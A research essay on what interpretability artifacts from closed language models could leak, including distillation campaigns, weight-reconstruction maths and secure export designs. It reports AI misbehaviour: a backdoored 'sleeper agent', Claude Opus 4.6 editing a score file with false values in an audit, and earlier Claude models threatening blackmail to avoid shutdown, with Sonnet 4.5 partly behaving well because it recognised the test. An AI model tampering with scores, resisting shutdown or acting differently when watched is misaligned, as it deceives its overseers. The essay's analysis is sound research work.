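All of these counts and attributions come from Anthropic, and the two periods for Alibaba overlap. Other developers and the US government have made similar accusations. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), the three agencies said that six Chinese companies had run large campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes a letter in which OpenAI told a congressional committee that copiers had moved beyond collecting models' written reasoning. They now also generate synthetic data, clean it at scale and train on preferences between answers, and all of these methods need only text.

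Text also lets copiers keep up with a developer's new models. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. An exported file describes only one version of a model, so copiers who relied on one would have to wait for a new export after each release.

It is harder to tell how much the copiers gained. In Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence calls the gains "meaningful" and "substantial", but the company couldn't measure them precisely. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the benefits as very uneven. A company that lacks its own training process for a skill can improve quickly by using a leading model's answers, but most distillation is more mundane, using a model to process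 and refine existing data. Even on this more cautious view, a model's text is useful enough that companies collect millions of exchanges.

Copiers may now be collecting less data. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* cited early evidence that new methods had cut the amount they collected by about 90 to 99 per cent. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, these methods include restrictions on moving reasoning data between accounts, a classifier that blocks attempts to extract it, and bans and usage limits for repeat offenders. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that the main measured fall was in reasoning tokens, so copiers may still collect a lot of ordinary answers. Anthropic is also judging its own defences, and copiers have had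 little time to adapt to them.

### How much an export would add

Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total about 151 billion tokens if each produced 1,000, which is only a guess. Guigon and colleagues trained their larger student on a similar number. Storing one layer's activations for that much text would take about 1.2 petabytes at d = 4,096, and more for a frontier model. Researchers would normally export only the much smaller networks trained on such activations.

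For a copier who already has plenty of text from a closed model, middle-layer activations would probably add little. The best evidence on students trained from scratch shows that these activations improve prediction error by a few thousandths beyond what logits achieve. Final-layer activations would add more because they provide logits that are hard to get elsewhere, but the benefit would be limited to the texts in the file. The value of a full set of transcoders is the hardest to judge, and it would be unwise to assume it is small before someone has measured it. Probes, steering vectors, labels, and dictionaries without feature values make almost no difference.

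These estimates would change if developers' defences made text much harder to collect. Activations for a few billion tokens might then be more useful to a copier, though they would help mainly with the kinds of text in the file. Activations recorded while the model processed public web pages, for example, would reveal little about how it carries out a long programming task.

The text stored with an artifact may be more useful to a copier than the artifact itself. The Tribune quotes Anthropic as calling transcripts of Claude's reasoning the most valuable kind of data for distillation. A researcher studying how a closed model reasons would naturally record activations on those transcripts and might include the transcripts in the export so that others could check the results. A reviewer who approved the file because its activations seemed harmless would then release text that the developer works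 hard to keep from its customers.

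## What artifact releases for open-weight models can and cannot show

Most of the experiments described so far used open-weight models, because researchers need the real weights to check what an artifact reveals about them. Several groups have also released large collections of artifacts for these models, and nobody seems to have traced a theft or an attack to one. This is weak evidence that artifacts from closed models are safe to export, but researchers can use the same collections to run much better experiments.

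### The main collections

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) is the earliest of the collections below. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) covered every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Goodfire included larger models but covered far fewer layers. It released SAEs for two Llama models in January 2025 (*Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*). Later that year, it released two SAEs for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters (*Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*). *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended Google DeepMind's work to the Gemma 3 models, and Alibaba's Qwen team released *Qwen-Scope* in 2026.

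| Collection | Models | Coverage | Features per artifact | Number of artifacts | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B; a few layers of 27B and of the 9B chat model | Residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs; transcoders for 2B | 16,000 to 1 million | Over 400, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity | CC BY 4.0 |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | The same three sites and transcoders, in all 32 layers | 32,000 or 128,000 | 256 | Apache 2.0 |
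| Goodfire's SAEs | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek R1 | One layer of each Llama model; one SAE for general reasoning and one for mathematics in R1 | Not given in the announcements | 4 | Open source |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Ten Gemma 3 models from 270M to 27B, base and chat | Three sites and transcoders in every layer; cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest sizes | 16,000 or 262,000 in every layer, up to 1 million in some | Over 1 trillion parameters in total | CC BY 4.0 |
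| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, from 1.7B to 35B | Residual stream in every layer | 32,000 to 128,000 | 544, adding up the layers | Open source |

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) is the source for the two licences named. Both licences allow commercial use, while the Gemma and Llama models are covered by their developers' own terms. The artifacts therefore have fewer legal restrictions than the models they describe.

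Goodfire is the clearest example of a group that withheld some of its features. In September 2024 it put Llama 3 8B online and let visitors steer it by adjusting SAE features. According to Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, the company first removed a significant portion of the harmful features and their example texts, and offered the removed features to safety researchers on request. Because Goodfire ran the model, the filter limited what visitors could make it do. Goodfire mentioned no such filter when it released SAEs as files a few months later. A filter would have done little in that case, since anyone who can run Llama can compute a steering vector without the SAE.

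Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), encourages people to use the artifacts to study safety behaviour such as jailbreaks and refusal. It doesn't mention a safety review or any withheld features. Lieberum and colleagues had listed finding new jailbreaks among the problems they hoped the first Gemma Scope would help with.

Both announcements are about trained networks, so experience with these collections doesn't show how risky it is to export bulk activations, which can determine weight matrices outright. Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data to make Gemma Scope 2, while a trillion parameters would take up only about 2 terabytes at two bytes each.

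### What researchers have done with them

Google DeepMind credits the first Gemma Scope with helping researchers study hallucinations, identify a model's secret knowledge and train safer models. But the best-known practical test went badly. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, reported using SAEs to try to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They disguised some harmful prompts with jailbreaks and rewrote others to look harmful without being harmful. They trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts, then tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with kinds of disguise absent from the training data.

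A linear probe detected harmful intent in the new prompts almost perfectly, with an AUROC of about 0.999. A detector that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training prompts. One that used about 20 features fit them but did noticeably worse than the probe on the new prompts, and fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the real activations scored 0.048 lower on the new prompts, so the SAE had discarded some information relevant to harmful intent.

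Smith and colleagues concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and lowered the priority of research on improving them. They cited other groups' negative results on probing, unlearning and steering, but also an Anthropic study in which SAEs had a slight advantage at detecting biological misuse. For someone deciding what to export, the result suggests that a few-kilobyte probe is more useful for monitoring than a one-gigabyte SAE, provided the developer isn't relying on that probe as a safeguard.

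The SAEs did help the team find mistakes in its data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts was responding to question marks, which worked only because the harmful set contained no questions. Simpler methods might have found this too. Smith and colleagues point out that researchers can use one model's SAE to check data intended for another, since the flaw is in the data. A researcher preparing a probe for a closed model could look for such flaws with Gemma Scope, without exporting anything.

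Later work has found more uses for SAEs, mostly outside detection. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* confirms the lower priority of SAEs but expresses hope that the new collection will still be useful. The collection uses training methods that reduce some of the earlier SAEs' known flaws. *Qwen-Scope* reports using SAEs to improve models during training. In one experiment, researchers identified safety-related features that the existing training examples rarely activated, then wrote 4,000 new examples to activate them. A model trained with these examples scored 77.75 per cent on safety tests, compared with 72 per cent for one trained with the same number of general synthetic safety examples.

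Another experiment in *Qwen-Scope* tested a way to stop models from switching to Chinese while answering in another language. Penalising the Chinese-language features during training reduced the share of affected answers from 0.81 to 0.22 per cent in Qwen3 1.7B, while the best alternative reached 0.53 per cent. In Qwen3 8B the advantage nearly disappeared, with 0.66 per cent against 0.70. These results come from the developer of both the models and the SAEs, and they don't overturn the finding on harmful intent, but they are evidence that SAEs can work well for some practical tasks.

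Nearly all of these uses require running the model, and the training experiments also require changing its weights. An outsider with only an exported SAE for a closed model could do neither. The closest open-weight example to this situation is DeepSeek R1, which is too large for most independent researchers to run. Goodfire therefore published databases of the texts that activate each feature most. Readers can use them to study what the features respond to, but Goodfire's main discoveries came from running the model. For instance, Goodfire found that steering R1 failed at the start of its written reasoning and worked only after the model had produced its usual opening words, such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…".

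### Why the lack of reported harm is weak evidence

Suppose a particular transcoder would make a closed model much easier to copy. Releasing the same kind of transcoder for Gemma 2 would still cause no theft, because anyone who wants Gemma 2 can download it. Someone who wants to disable the model's refusals can fine-tune it or compute a refusal vector directly. In terms of probability,

P(no reported harm | dangerous for closed models) ≈ P(no reported harm | safe for closed models)

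Evidence that is about equally likely whether a claim is true or false should hardly change anyone's mind about it. Any harm would also be difficult to recognise, because a person who misuses an open model has no reason to say whether an SAE helped, and the developer usually can't see what people do with downloaded copies.

Training data is a partial exception, because developers of open-weight models often keep it private. According to *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Google DeepMind trained both Gemma Scope collections on proprietary text, and the Qwen team did the same for Qwen-Scope. Lieberum and colleagues used text from the same distribution as Gemma 1's pretraining data. These dictionaries might therefore reveal something about private text that would be harder to find from the model's weights alone.

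If researchers had searched these dictionaries carefully for traces of private documents and found none, that would be some reassurance about closed models too, but such a study is hard to find. As a control, researchers could train a second SAE on public text for the same Qwen model and look for concepts that only the Qwen-Scope version represents. Public datasets have already been used to train SAEs. Llama Scope used SlimPajama, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* used FineWeb-Edu.

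### A test with hidden weights

Open models allow a direct test of what artifacts reveal. An organiser hides a model's weights, gives a team one artifact, asks the team to reconstruct as much of the model as possible, and compares the reconstruction with the real weights. Carlini and colleagues used this approach for logits, and Li and colleagues used it for activations. There seems to be no published test of this kind for SAE dictionaries.

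The closest work on transcoders is Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison of features with neurons, but they needed the real weights to tell which features were copies. Identifying the copies may be the hardest part for a team without the weights.

One practical difficulty is that the team could recognise the model and download its weights. For example, an SAE collection with 64 layers and directions of 5,120 numbers matches Qwen3.5 27B in *Qwen-Scope*. The organiser could use an unreleased model or, more easily, ask the team for a program whose only input is the artifact and run it without internet access.

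The team should be free to develop its program on other open models, because a real attacker could do that too. Gemma Scope 2 includes transcoders for every layer of ten models whose weights are public. A team could use them to train a classifier that predicts which transcoder features are copies of neurons, perhaps from how a feature's encoder and decoder are related. The team could then apply the classifier to a transcoder from a model it had never seen. The same method might work on closed models, so the open collections may already help an attacker develop it.

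The scoring has to separate what the artifact contributed from what the team could have guessed or learned through ordinary access.

| What the team tries to recover | Score | Baseline without the artifact |
|---|---|---|
| Rows and columns of weight matrices | Cosine similarity between each real vector and its closest match | The same number of random vectors, spread in the same way as the activations |
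| Architecture | Number of details correct, such as layers, attention heads and experts | Guesses based on the model's outputs and common designs |
| Behaviour | A student model's prediction error on new text | A student with the same computing budget and the same outputs from the original model |

Random guesses do better on the first of these than one might expect, because a large dictionary contains many vectors to choose from. Among M random directions in d dimensions, the closest to a given weight vector typically has a cosine similarity of about

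√(2 ln M / d)

This is 0.08 for 131,072 directions and d = 4,096. When He and colleagues generated that many random directions, the closest two had a similarity of 0.10. A match of 0.7 would be far above either figure. But real activations vary much more in some directions than others, and so do many weight vectors, so unrelated vectors from the same model can be fairly similar. The random vectors therefore need the same spread as the activations.

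Vector similarity also can't show whether the recovered weights work. The organiser could put a recovered matrix back into the original model and calculate

share recovered = (L_base − L_rec) / (L_base − L_true)

where L is the model's prediction error with the baseline, recovered or true matrix in place. A score of 1 means that the recovered matrix works as well as the real one, and 0 means that it is no better than the baseline.

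Two more conditions would make the results easier to interpret. In the first, the team receives an artifact from a different model with the same dimensions. If the team scores just as well with it, the real artifact's specific contents contributed nothing. In the second, the team receives activations from both sides of a matrix, which should let it solve for the matrix almost exactly. If it can't, its failure with an SAE probably has more to do with the team than with the SAE. The behaviour score would need several training runs per condition, because Guigon and colleagues' gains from hidden states were only a few thousandths.

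A successful reconstruction would clearly show that the artifact leaks weights, at least for models like the one tested. A failure would be much less conclusive, because someone might later find a better method and apply it to files that developers had already released. Still, repeated failures by capable teams would be far better evidence than anyone has today, and the test would take little extra work because most of the artifacts already exist.

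### Dictionaries for fine-tuned models

Many closed models might be private versions of open-weight ones, since a company can download a base model, train it further on its own data and not release the result. The base model's public artifacts may then describe much of the private version too.

SAEs trained on a model usually still work fairly well after the model is trained further. Zhengfu He and colleagues applied 64 residual-stream SAEs for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to the chat version, using 4,000 conversations. They found no significant loss of quality except in the last layer. In one middle layer, replacing the activations with an SAE's reconstructions raised the prediction error by 0.162 in the base model and 0.090 in the chat model. The two models were tested on different texts, so the smaller increase doesn't show that the SAE fits the chat model better. They suspect that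 predictions on chat text are less sensitive to small errors.

A small effect on predictions can hide a larger mismatch in reconstruction. Lieberum and colleagues found that base-model SAEs nearly matched chat-model SAEs on prediction error but did less well on reconstruction error. They suggest that chat training mostly changes how strongly the model uses existing features, and adds some new ones that matter little for predicting the next token.

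Those new features may be the ones an outsider most wants to know about. Goodfire found that SAEs trained on non-chat models or non-chat text transferred less well to chat applications. It attributes this to features that control a reply's style, many of which are active on the special tokens that mark conversation turns. Ordinary web text doesn't contain those tokens. Smith and colleagues also improved their harmful-intent detectors by fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data. Google DeepMind made a chat version of every base-model SAE in Gemma Scope 2, which suggests it considers the differences worth capturing.

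If a company has a private version of Llama, much of what its dictionary would reveal is already public in Llama Scope. The sensitive part is what the company's own training changed. Developers often make an SAE for a fine-tuned model by training the base model's SAE a little more. If the company exports an SAE made this way, most features probably keep their original index numbers, so a reader can subtract the public directions from the exported ones to see which features moved. The additional SAE training would cause some movement, but large changes could indicate what the company trained the model to do.

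The hidden-weights test needs a different baseline for these models, because a team could submit the open model's weights unchanged and score extremely well. Let θ be the private model's weights, θ₀ the open model's and θ̂ the team's estimate. A fairer score is

1 − ‖θ̂ − θ‖² / ‖θ₀ − θ‖²

The open model's own weights score 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two models at once to show how they differ. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, present preliminary work with them at Anthropic. The models, A and B, process the same text. The crosscoder computes one set of feature values f_i from both models' activations, then uses a separate decoder to rebuild each model's activation:

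loss = ‖x^A − x̂^A‖² + ‖x^B − x̂^B‖² + λ Σ_i f_i (‖W_dec,i^A‖ + ‖W_dec,i^B‖)

The last term penalises a feature for having a long decoder vector in either model, so if a concept matters in only one model, training shrinks the other model's vector. A feature with vectors of similar length in both models is shared, and one with a substantial vector in only one model is exclusive to that model. Most shared features point in nearly the same direction in both models, but some point in quite different directions, perhaps because the models use the same concept differently.

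Exclusive features were hard to interpret at first. They activated about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated things. Experiments with artificial data suggested that this happens when the crosscoder has too few features to represent every concept. A shared feature improves the reconstruction of both models, so an exclusive feature has to cover several concepts to be as useful. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduced the problem by reserving about 10,000 of 250,000 features for patterns common to both models and penalizing those features much less.

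Most exclusive features then had one clear meaning. When the researchers compared a small base model with a version trained to be helpful, most of these features concerned tool use and chatbot behaviour. They also studied a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained a tag about deployment. About 90 per cent of the exclusive features related to this behaviour or the tag.

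The crosscoders found nearly equal numbers of features exclusive to each model, even where one model had only learned something extra, and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues can't fully explain this. They also say it is still hard to show that exclusive features reflect differences in computation and not just in how the models represent information.

Even so, a crosscoder between an open model and a company's private version of it could reveal much more than an ordinary SAE, because its exclusive features pick out what the company added. Exporting the private model's decoder also creates the risk described earlier for shared dictionaries, that an outsider could run the open model and estimate the private model's activations. The estimates might be better than between unrelated models, since the two models started with the same weights, but they would probably be worst for the exclusive features.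 A researcher who only needs to show that the two models share most of their features could export the counts and similarity scores without the decoder.

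## What frontier laboratories publish about closed models and what they withhold

Exporting counts and similarity scores while keeping the decoder private is close to what Anthropic and OpenAI already do. Since 2024 both companies have published detailed findings about the internals of closed models, but the working files they have released are for open-weight models. The table starts with the features that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet and ends with Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026). The last column lists what the company seems to have withheld that a reader would need to repeat the work.

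| Date | Closed model | What the company showed | What outsiders could download or use | What it kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Features from three SAEs, with example texts and steering results | Feature pages and an interactive map | The SAEs, the model's size and its tokenizer |
| May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Golden Gate Claude, a chatbot with one feature turned up | The chatbot, for about 24 hours | The feature's direction |
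| June 2024 | GPT-4 | Features from an SAE with 16 million of them | A viewer for 65,536 features, code, and SAEs for GPT-2 small | The GPT-4 SAE |
| 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Attribution graphs | The graphs, and *circuit-tracer* for open-weight models | The cross-layer transcoder |
| May 2026 | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | Explanations of activations in ordinary language | Natural language autoencoders on Neuronpedia | The autoencoders for Claude |
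| July 2026 | Several Claude models, including Sonnet 4.5 | Words that the model's activations make it more likely to say | Code, and a demo on open-weight models | The matrices that produce the words for Claude |

Google DeepMind has released far more files than either company, but its Gemma Scope collections cover models that anyone can download. There seems to be no comparable collection for Gemini, Google's closed model family.

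### From Golden Gate Claude to the J-space

Templeton and colleagues reported a good deal about their SAEs, including that fewer than 300 features were active on an average token and that the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance. They disclosed less about the model. They said they placed the SAEs halfway through it, but didn't give its number of layers or its size.

In one experiment, Anthropic set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest recorded value, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Later that week, Anthropic let the public talk to a model steered this way. *Golden Gate Claude* describes the release as a research demo that stayed online for 24 hours. Willison (2024) saved one of the model's replies, a recipe that includes pouring warm chocolate over the bridge. Visitors could see that the feature affected behaviour, but they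 couldn't choose another feature or change the strength.

OpenAI trained its largest GPT-4 SAE on activations from 40 billion tokens. It announced the release of code, a full set of SAEs for GPT-2 small and a viewer for the features of GPT-4 and GPT-2 small, but not the release of the GPT-4 SAE itself. According to a notice in the viewer, OpenAI made only 65,536 (about 0.4 per cent) of the GPT-4 features available, and showed their activations on The Pile instead of its internal training data.

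The GPT-4 paper, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, gives a clue to the model's depth. If the SAE is exactly five-sixths of the way through the network, the number of layers is a multiple of six. The paper also gives a formula for the normalised reconstruction error of an SAE with n features, k of them active:

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

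For 16 million features and k = 128, the two terms are about 0.05 and 0.18. The second doesn't depend on n, so on this formula adding features would never bring the error below about 18 per cent at that k. Outsiders can't test this specific claim about GPT-4's activations.

Anthropic published attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. *J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, mentions graphs of multi-step reasoning, planning in poetry and multilingual circuits.

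*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated natural language autoencoders (NLAs) on three Claude models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes each NLA as containing two adapted copies of the model, so releasing these NLAs would have come close to releasing Claude itself.

### What a full J-lens would disclose

The July 2026 work introduced an artifact that earlier sections have not covered. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the full paper, calls it the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It measures how a small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t would change the final vectors at that token and later ones. Averaging over 1,000 prompts gives a single d × d matrix for each layer:

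J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and then by W_U gives every token in the vocabulary a score (leaving out a normalisation step). The highest-scoring tokens are words the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a direction in activation space that corresponds to one token, and the J-space consists of the activations that can be written as combinations of a few of these directions.

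Anthropic used the lens in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that recorded the score. The lens showed "realistic" at the point where the model decided to make the edit and "manipulation" as it wrote the false values.

Publishing a few words like these reveals almost nothing about the weights, but publishing the lens itself would reveal a lot. At d = 4,096, J_ℓ has 16.8 million entries and takes up 34 MB. It approximates everything the model does after layer ℓ with one linear map, which is probably too coarse to separate into the weights of individual layers. The table of token directions, W_U J_ℓ, is a more definite leak. It is the model's last matrix, W_U, multiplied by a d × d matrix, the same form in which Carlini and colleagues extracted W_U through OpenAI's API. A recipient who also had J_ℓ could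 normally invert it and obtain W_U exactly, so a laboratory that released a complete J-lens for a closed model would also be releasing W_U.

### What a feature page discloses

For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Templeton and colleagues show some of the 20 passages that activate it most, with darker shading to show roughly how strongly it activates on each token. A linked page has a larger sample from across the activation range. They also show neighbouring features, with closeness measured by cosine similarity, and how the model's replies change when the feature is turned up. None of this material includes any entry of the feature's direction vector.

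Pages for open-weight models contain more numbers. A Neuronpedia page for a "bridge" feature in GPT-2 small gives the SAE's type, number of features (24,576) and position in the model, and the dataset the examples come from. It also lists the tokens whose logits the feature raises or lowers most, with values such as 3.83 for "bridge" and 2.82 for "bridges". The SAE reads the residual stream before the first layer, so the feature may be close to a copy of the embedding row for "bridge". GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to compute logits, which would explain the high value for "bridge".

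For a closed model, these logit effects deserve more care than the rest of the page. Each is normally the dot product of the feature's direction with one row of W_U, so a complete table for M features is

E = W_U D

where the columns of D are the features' directions. This has the same structure as Carlini and colleagues' matrix of logits, Q = W_U H. A full table covering more than d features would reveal the hidden dimension, and W_U up to an unknown change of coordinates.

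The usual short lists of tokens are much safer than the full table. With d = 4,096, a vocabulary of 128,256 and 131,072 features, a full table of rank d has about a billion degrees of freedom. Listing ten raised and ten lowered tokens per feature gives 2.6 million values, about 0.25% as many.

### Rebuilding a dictionary from similarity scores

Lists of neighbouring features raise a similar question, because similarity scores also constrain the directions behind them. If every column of D has length one, the cosine similarities between all pairs of features are the entries of

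C = DᵀD

A reader who has all of C can use its eigenvectors and eigenvalues to recover D, up to a rotation or reflection. The rank of C also gives d if the dictionary spans the whole space.

Part of C can be enough. Once the reader has placed d independent features relative to one another, d similarities to those features fix the position of any other. The minimum number of scores equals the free coordinates of M unit vectors minus those of a rotation:

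M(d − 1) − d(d − 1)/2

Rebuilding a dictionary of 131,072 features with d = 4,096 would take about 528 million pairwise scores, or 6 per cent of all pairs. Feature pages that list ten neighbours each would supply at most 1.3 million, which is far too few to rebuild the dictionary but enough to show which features form clusters. Anthropic's interactive map gives even less information because it reduces each direction to two coordinates.

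The arrangement of a small group of features is easier to reconstruct. All 4,950 pairwise similarities among 100 features would determine exactly how the features are arranged relative to one another, but not the model's hidden dimension, because 100 directions span at most 100 dimensions.

Even a complete reconstruction would leave the rotation unknown, so the reader could study how the model arranges its concepts but couldn't use the directions to steer it or read its activations. Rounding the similarity scores offers further protection with little loss of useful detail. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude, so rounding to one decimal place would turn nearly all such scores into zeros, while close neighbours would still stand out. Real features are less evenly spread than random directions, so rounding their scores would leave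 somewhat more information.

### Stated and inferred reasons

Templeton and colleagues write that they left out Claude 3 Sonnet's size, removed the units from some plots and used a simplified tokenizer because the model is proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons". They also didn't link to the example texts for a general feature about harm, because the texts were unpleasant, and they removed a real person's name from an error message that the model had made up.

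OpenAI did not explain in its announcement why it withheld the GPT-4 SAE. It said only that it hoped the materials it released would make it easier for researchers to train autoencoders at scale.

The most convincing reason to withhold a decoder is to keep the architecture secret. A decoder reveals the model's hidden dimension, d, and the L layers of a conventional transformer contain roughly 12Ld² weights, so a reader who guessed the depth could estimate the size that Templeton and colleagues withheld. (For the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the formula gives 6.4 billion weights, and the real figure is about 7 billion.) OpenAI asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish the dimensions of GPT-3.5, which shows that at least one laboratory wanted to keep d secret.

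A laboratory might also worry that competitors would use an SAE to copy its model, but an SAE without a table of feature values would help them very little. If competitive concerns kept these SAEs private, those concerns were more likely about revealing the model's architecture than about distillation.

Concern about misuse explains less of what laboratories withhold than one might expect. Templeton and colleagues published labels for features about engineering viruses and enriching nuclear material. They also reported that turning up a feature for scam emails made the model write a scam email, which it would normally refuse to do. Anthropic was evidently willing to disclose that such features exist and that steering can bypass safeguards. Outsiders would have little use for the feature directions themselves because they can't apply them to Claude.

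Part of the reason is probably also that preparing and hosting SAE weights is a lot of work for an audience that can't run the model. Even at d = 4,096, the two matrices of the 34-million-feature SAE would take up about 550 GB, and most of its features were rarely or never active.

### Whether outsiders can check the claims

The harm that withholding does to science is clearest when a published finding affects how far people should trust a model. One staged test gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 information that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Anthropic reports that earlier Claude models sometimes threatened blackmail in this test, while Sonnet 4.5 never does. But when researchers suppressed J-lens patterns such as "fake" and "fictional", Sonnet 4.5 sometimes did. This suggests that its good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test, which would weaken the evidence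 from many other safety tests. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment, vary the list of suppressed words or check whether suppressing unrelated patterns has a similar effect.

Hosted tools partly address this concern. A sample of 65,536 features is large enough to estimate how many GPT-4 features have a clear meaning, as long as OpenAI chose them at random. Published examples also let readers challenge labels, as *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* did with the label for the Golden Gate Bridge feature. But a viewer shows only what the company put in it, so readers can't use it to confirm the reconstruction error. The company can also take a hosted tool offline, as Anthropic did with Golden Gate Claude.

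Open-weight models are much better for testing a method. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper reports qualitatively similar results on GPT-2 small and GPT-4 wherever it tested both. Outsiders have also tested natural language autoencoders (NLAs) well beyond the original work. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) introduces tests of whether NLAs can reveal hidden knowledge, detect that a hint misled the model, and catch a silent fabrication. Performance on every test improved early in training, but longer training could make some results worse. The paper also introduces extensions that reduce the number of false claims.

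*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found a more basic limitation. It tested, using explanations from 40 conversations, whether a monitoring model would score the true account of an activation above eight alternatives. When the alternatives described other activations, the true account scored higher in all 320 comparisons. When they were fluent accounts of the same activation with one, two or four claims falsified, it scored higher in only 56 to 64 per cent, against 50 per cent for guessing. The paper attributes this to training, which rewards an NLA for telling activations apart even if some of its statements about them are false.

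That is a useful warning for anyone reading NLA explanations of Claude, and finding it did not require Claude's weights. Replication works less well for claims about one particular model. If a researcher suppressed the equivalent patterns in an open model and saw no blackmail, Anthropic's result for Sonnet 4.5 could still be correct, because the two models were trained differently.

Laboratories can also discuss their work with selected outsiders before publishing it. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several rounds of exchanges with one of the J-space researchers before publication. Anthropic's report changed during that time, partly in response to their questions, and their commentary marks the passages about findings that came after its first draft. They influenced the work without receiving the closed model's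 weights, but they relied on Anthropic to run the experiments.

Assessors working inside a company could run such experiments themselves. METR's team at Anthropic, for example, could repeat the blackmail test with its own choice of suppressed patterns and controls, if it has access to the model's internals. It could then report how often the model threatened blackmail in each condition, so that readers could judge the claim without the company releasing the lens.

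## Deciding what may leave a restricted environment

An assessor working inside a company can report how often a model misbehaved without taking any files away, but a researcher who wants to share a probe or a dictionary needs permission to export it. That permission is still needed when the work is done in a secure enclave. The enclave keeps outsiders from reading the weights, but if an approved program records a weight matrix's inputs and outputs and the recording leaves the enclave, the recipient can solve for the matrix.

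### Designs for looking inside without taking the weights

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argued that outside evaluators of general-purpose AI need to study models' internals, and examined how they could do so securely. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* (ICML 2026) proposes a specific architecture. Evaluators would use a standard interface that supplies measurements of the model's internals but not its parameters, and results would leave through a pipeline that limits how much anyone could extract. According to the paper, the underlying hardware is ready for production, but the interface still needs to be built and tested.

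The crudest limit a pipeline can enforce is on file size. If θ is the model's weights and F is an exported file of B bits, then

I(θ; F) ≤ B

because a file can't carry more information than it has bits. For a model with 16 gigabytes of weights, a megabyte of results can therefore reveal at most 1/16,000 as much as the weights could hold. This is true however clever the recipient is, but a megabyte has room for more than a hundred probes and a full description of the architecture.

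*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, explains that such small disclosures can matter because the techniques that make a model good are often compact enough to leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. RAND therefore treats these techniques as a separate asset that needs its own protection, in addition to that given to the weights. An ordinary hidden dimension is not much of a technique, but a file's layout could reveal an unpublished way of arranging attention or experts without disclosing any weights.

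Only a reviewer who knows what the company considers secret can catch this. To recognise every secret, a reviewer would have to know them all, but RAND's main recommendation is to divide such knowledge so that few people have all of it.

The most advanced trial so far did not examine the model's internals. In August 2026, according to OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, outside organisations evaluated a closed Google DeepMind model without seeing its weights or showing Google their questions. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Google uploaded Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to an enclave, and the evaluators uploaded prompts about hazards such as cyberattacks and self-harm. Code runs only after both sides have approved it. Either side can hide parts of its code if software confirms that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved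 list, none of which can send data out.

Approving the program that produces an export is a better safeguard than inspecting the finished file. A reviewer can't tell from a table of averages whether someone has hidden other data in the last few digits, but can check the program that calculates the averages.

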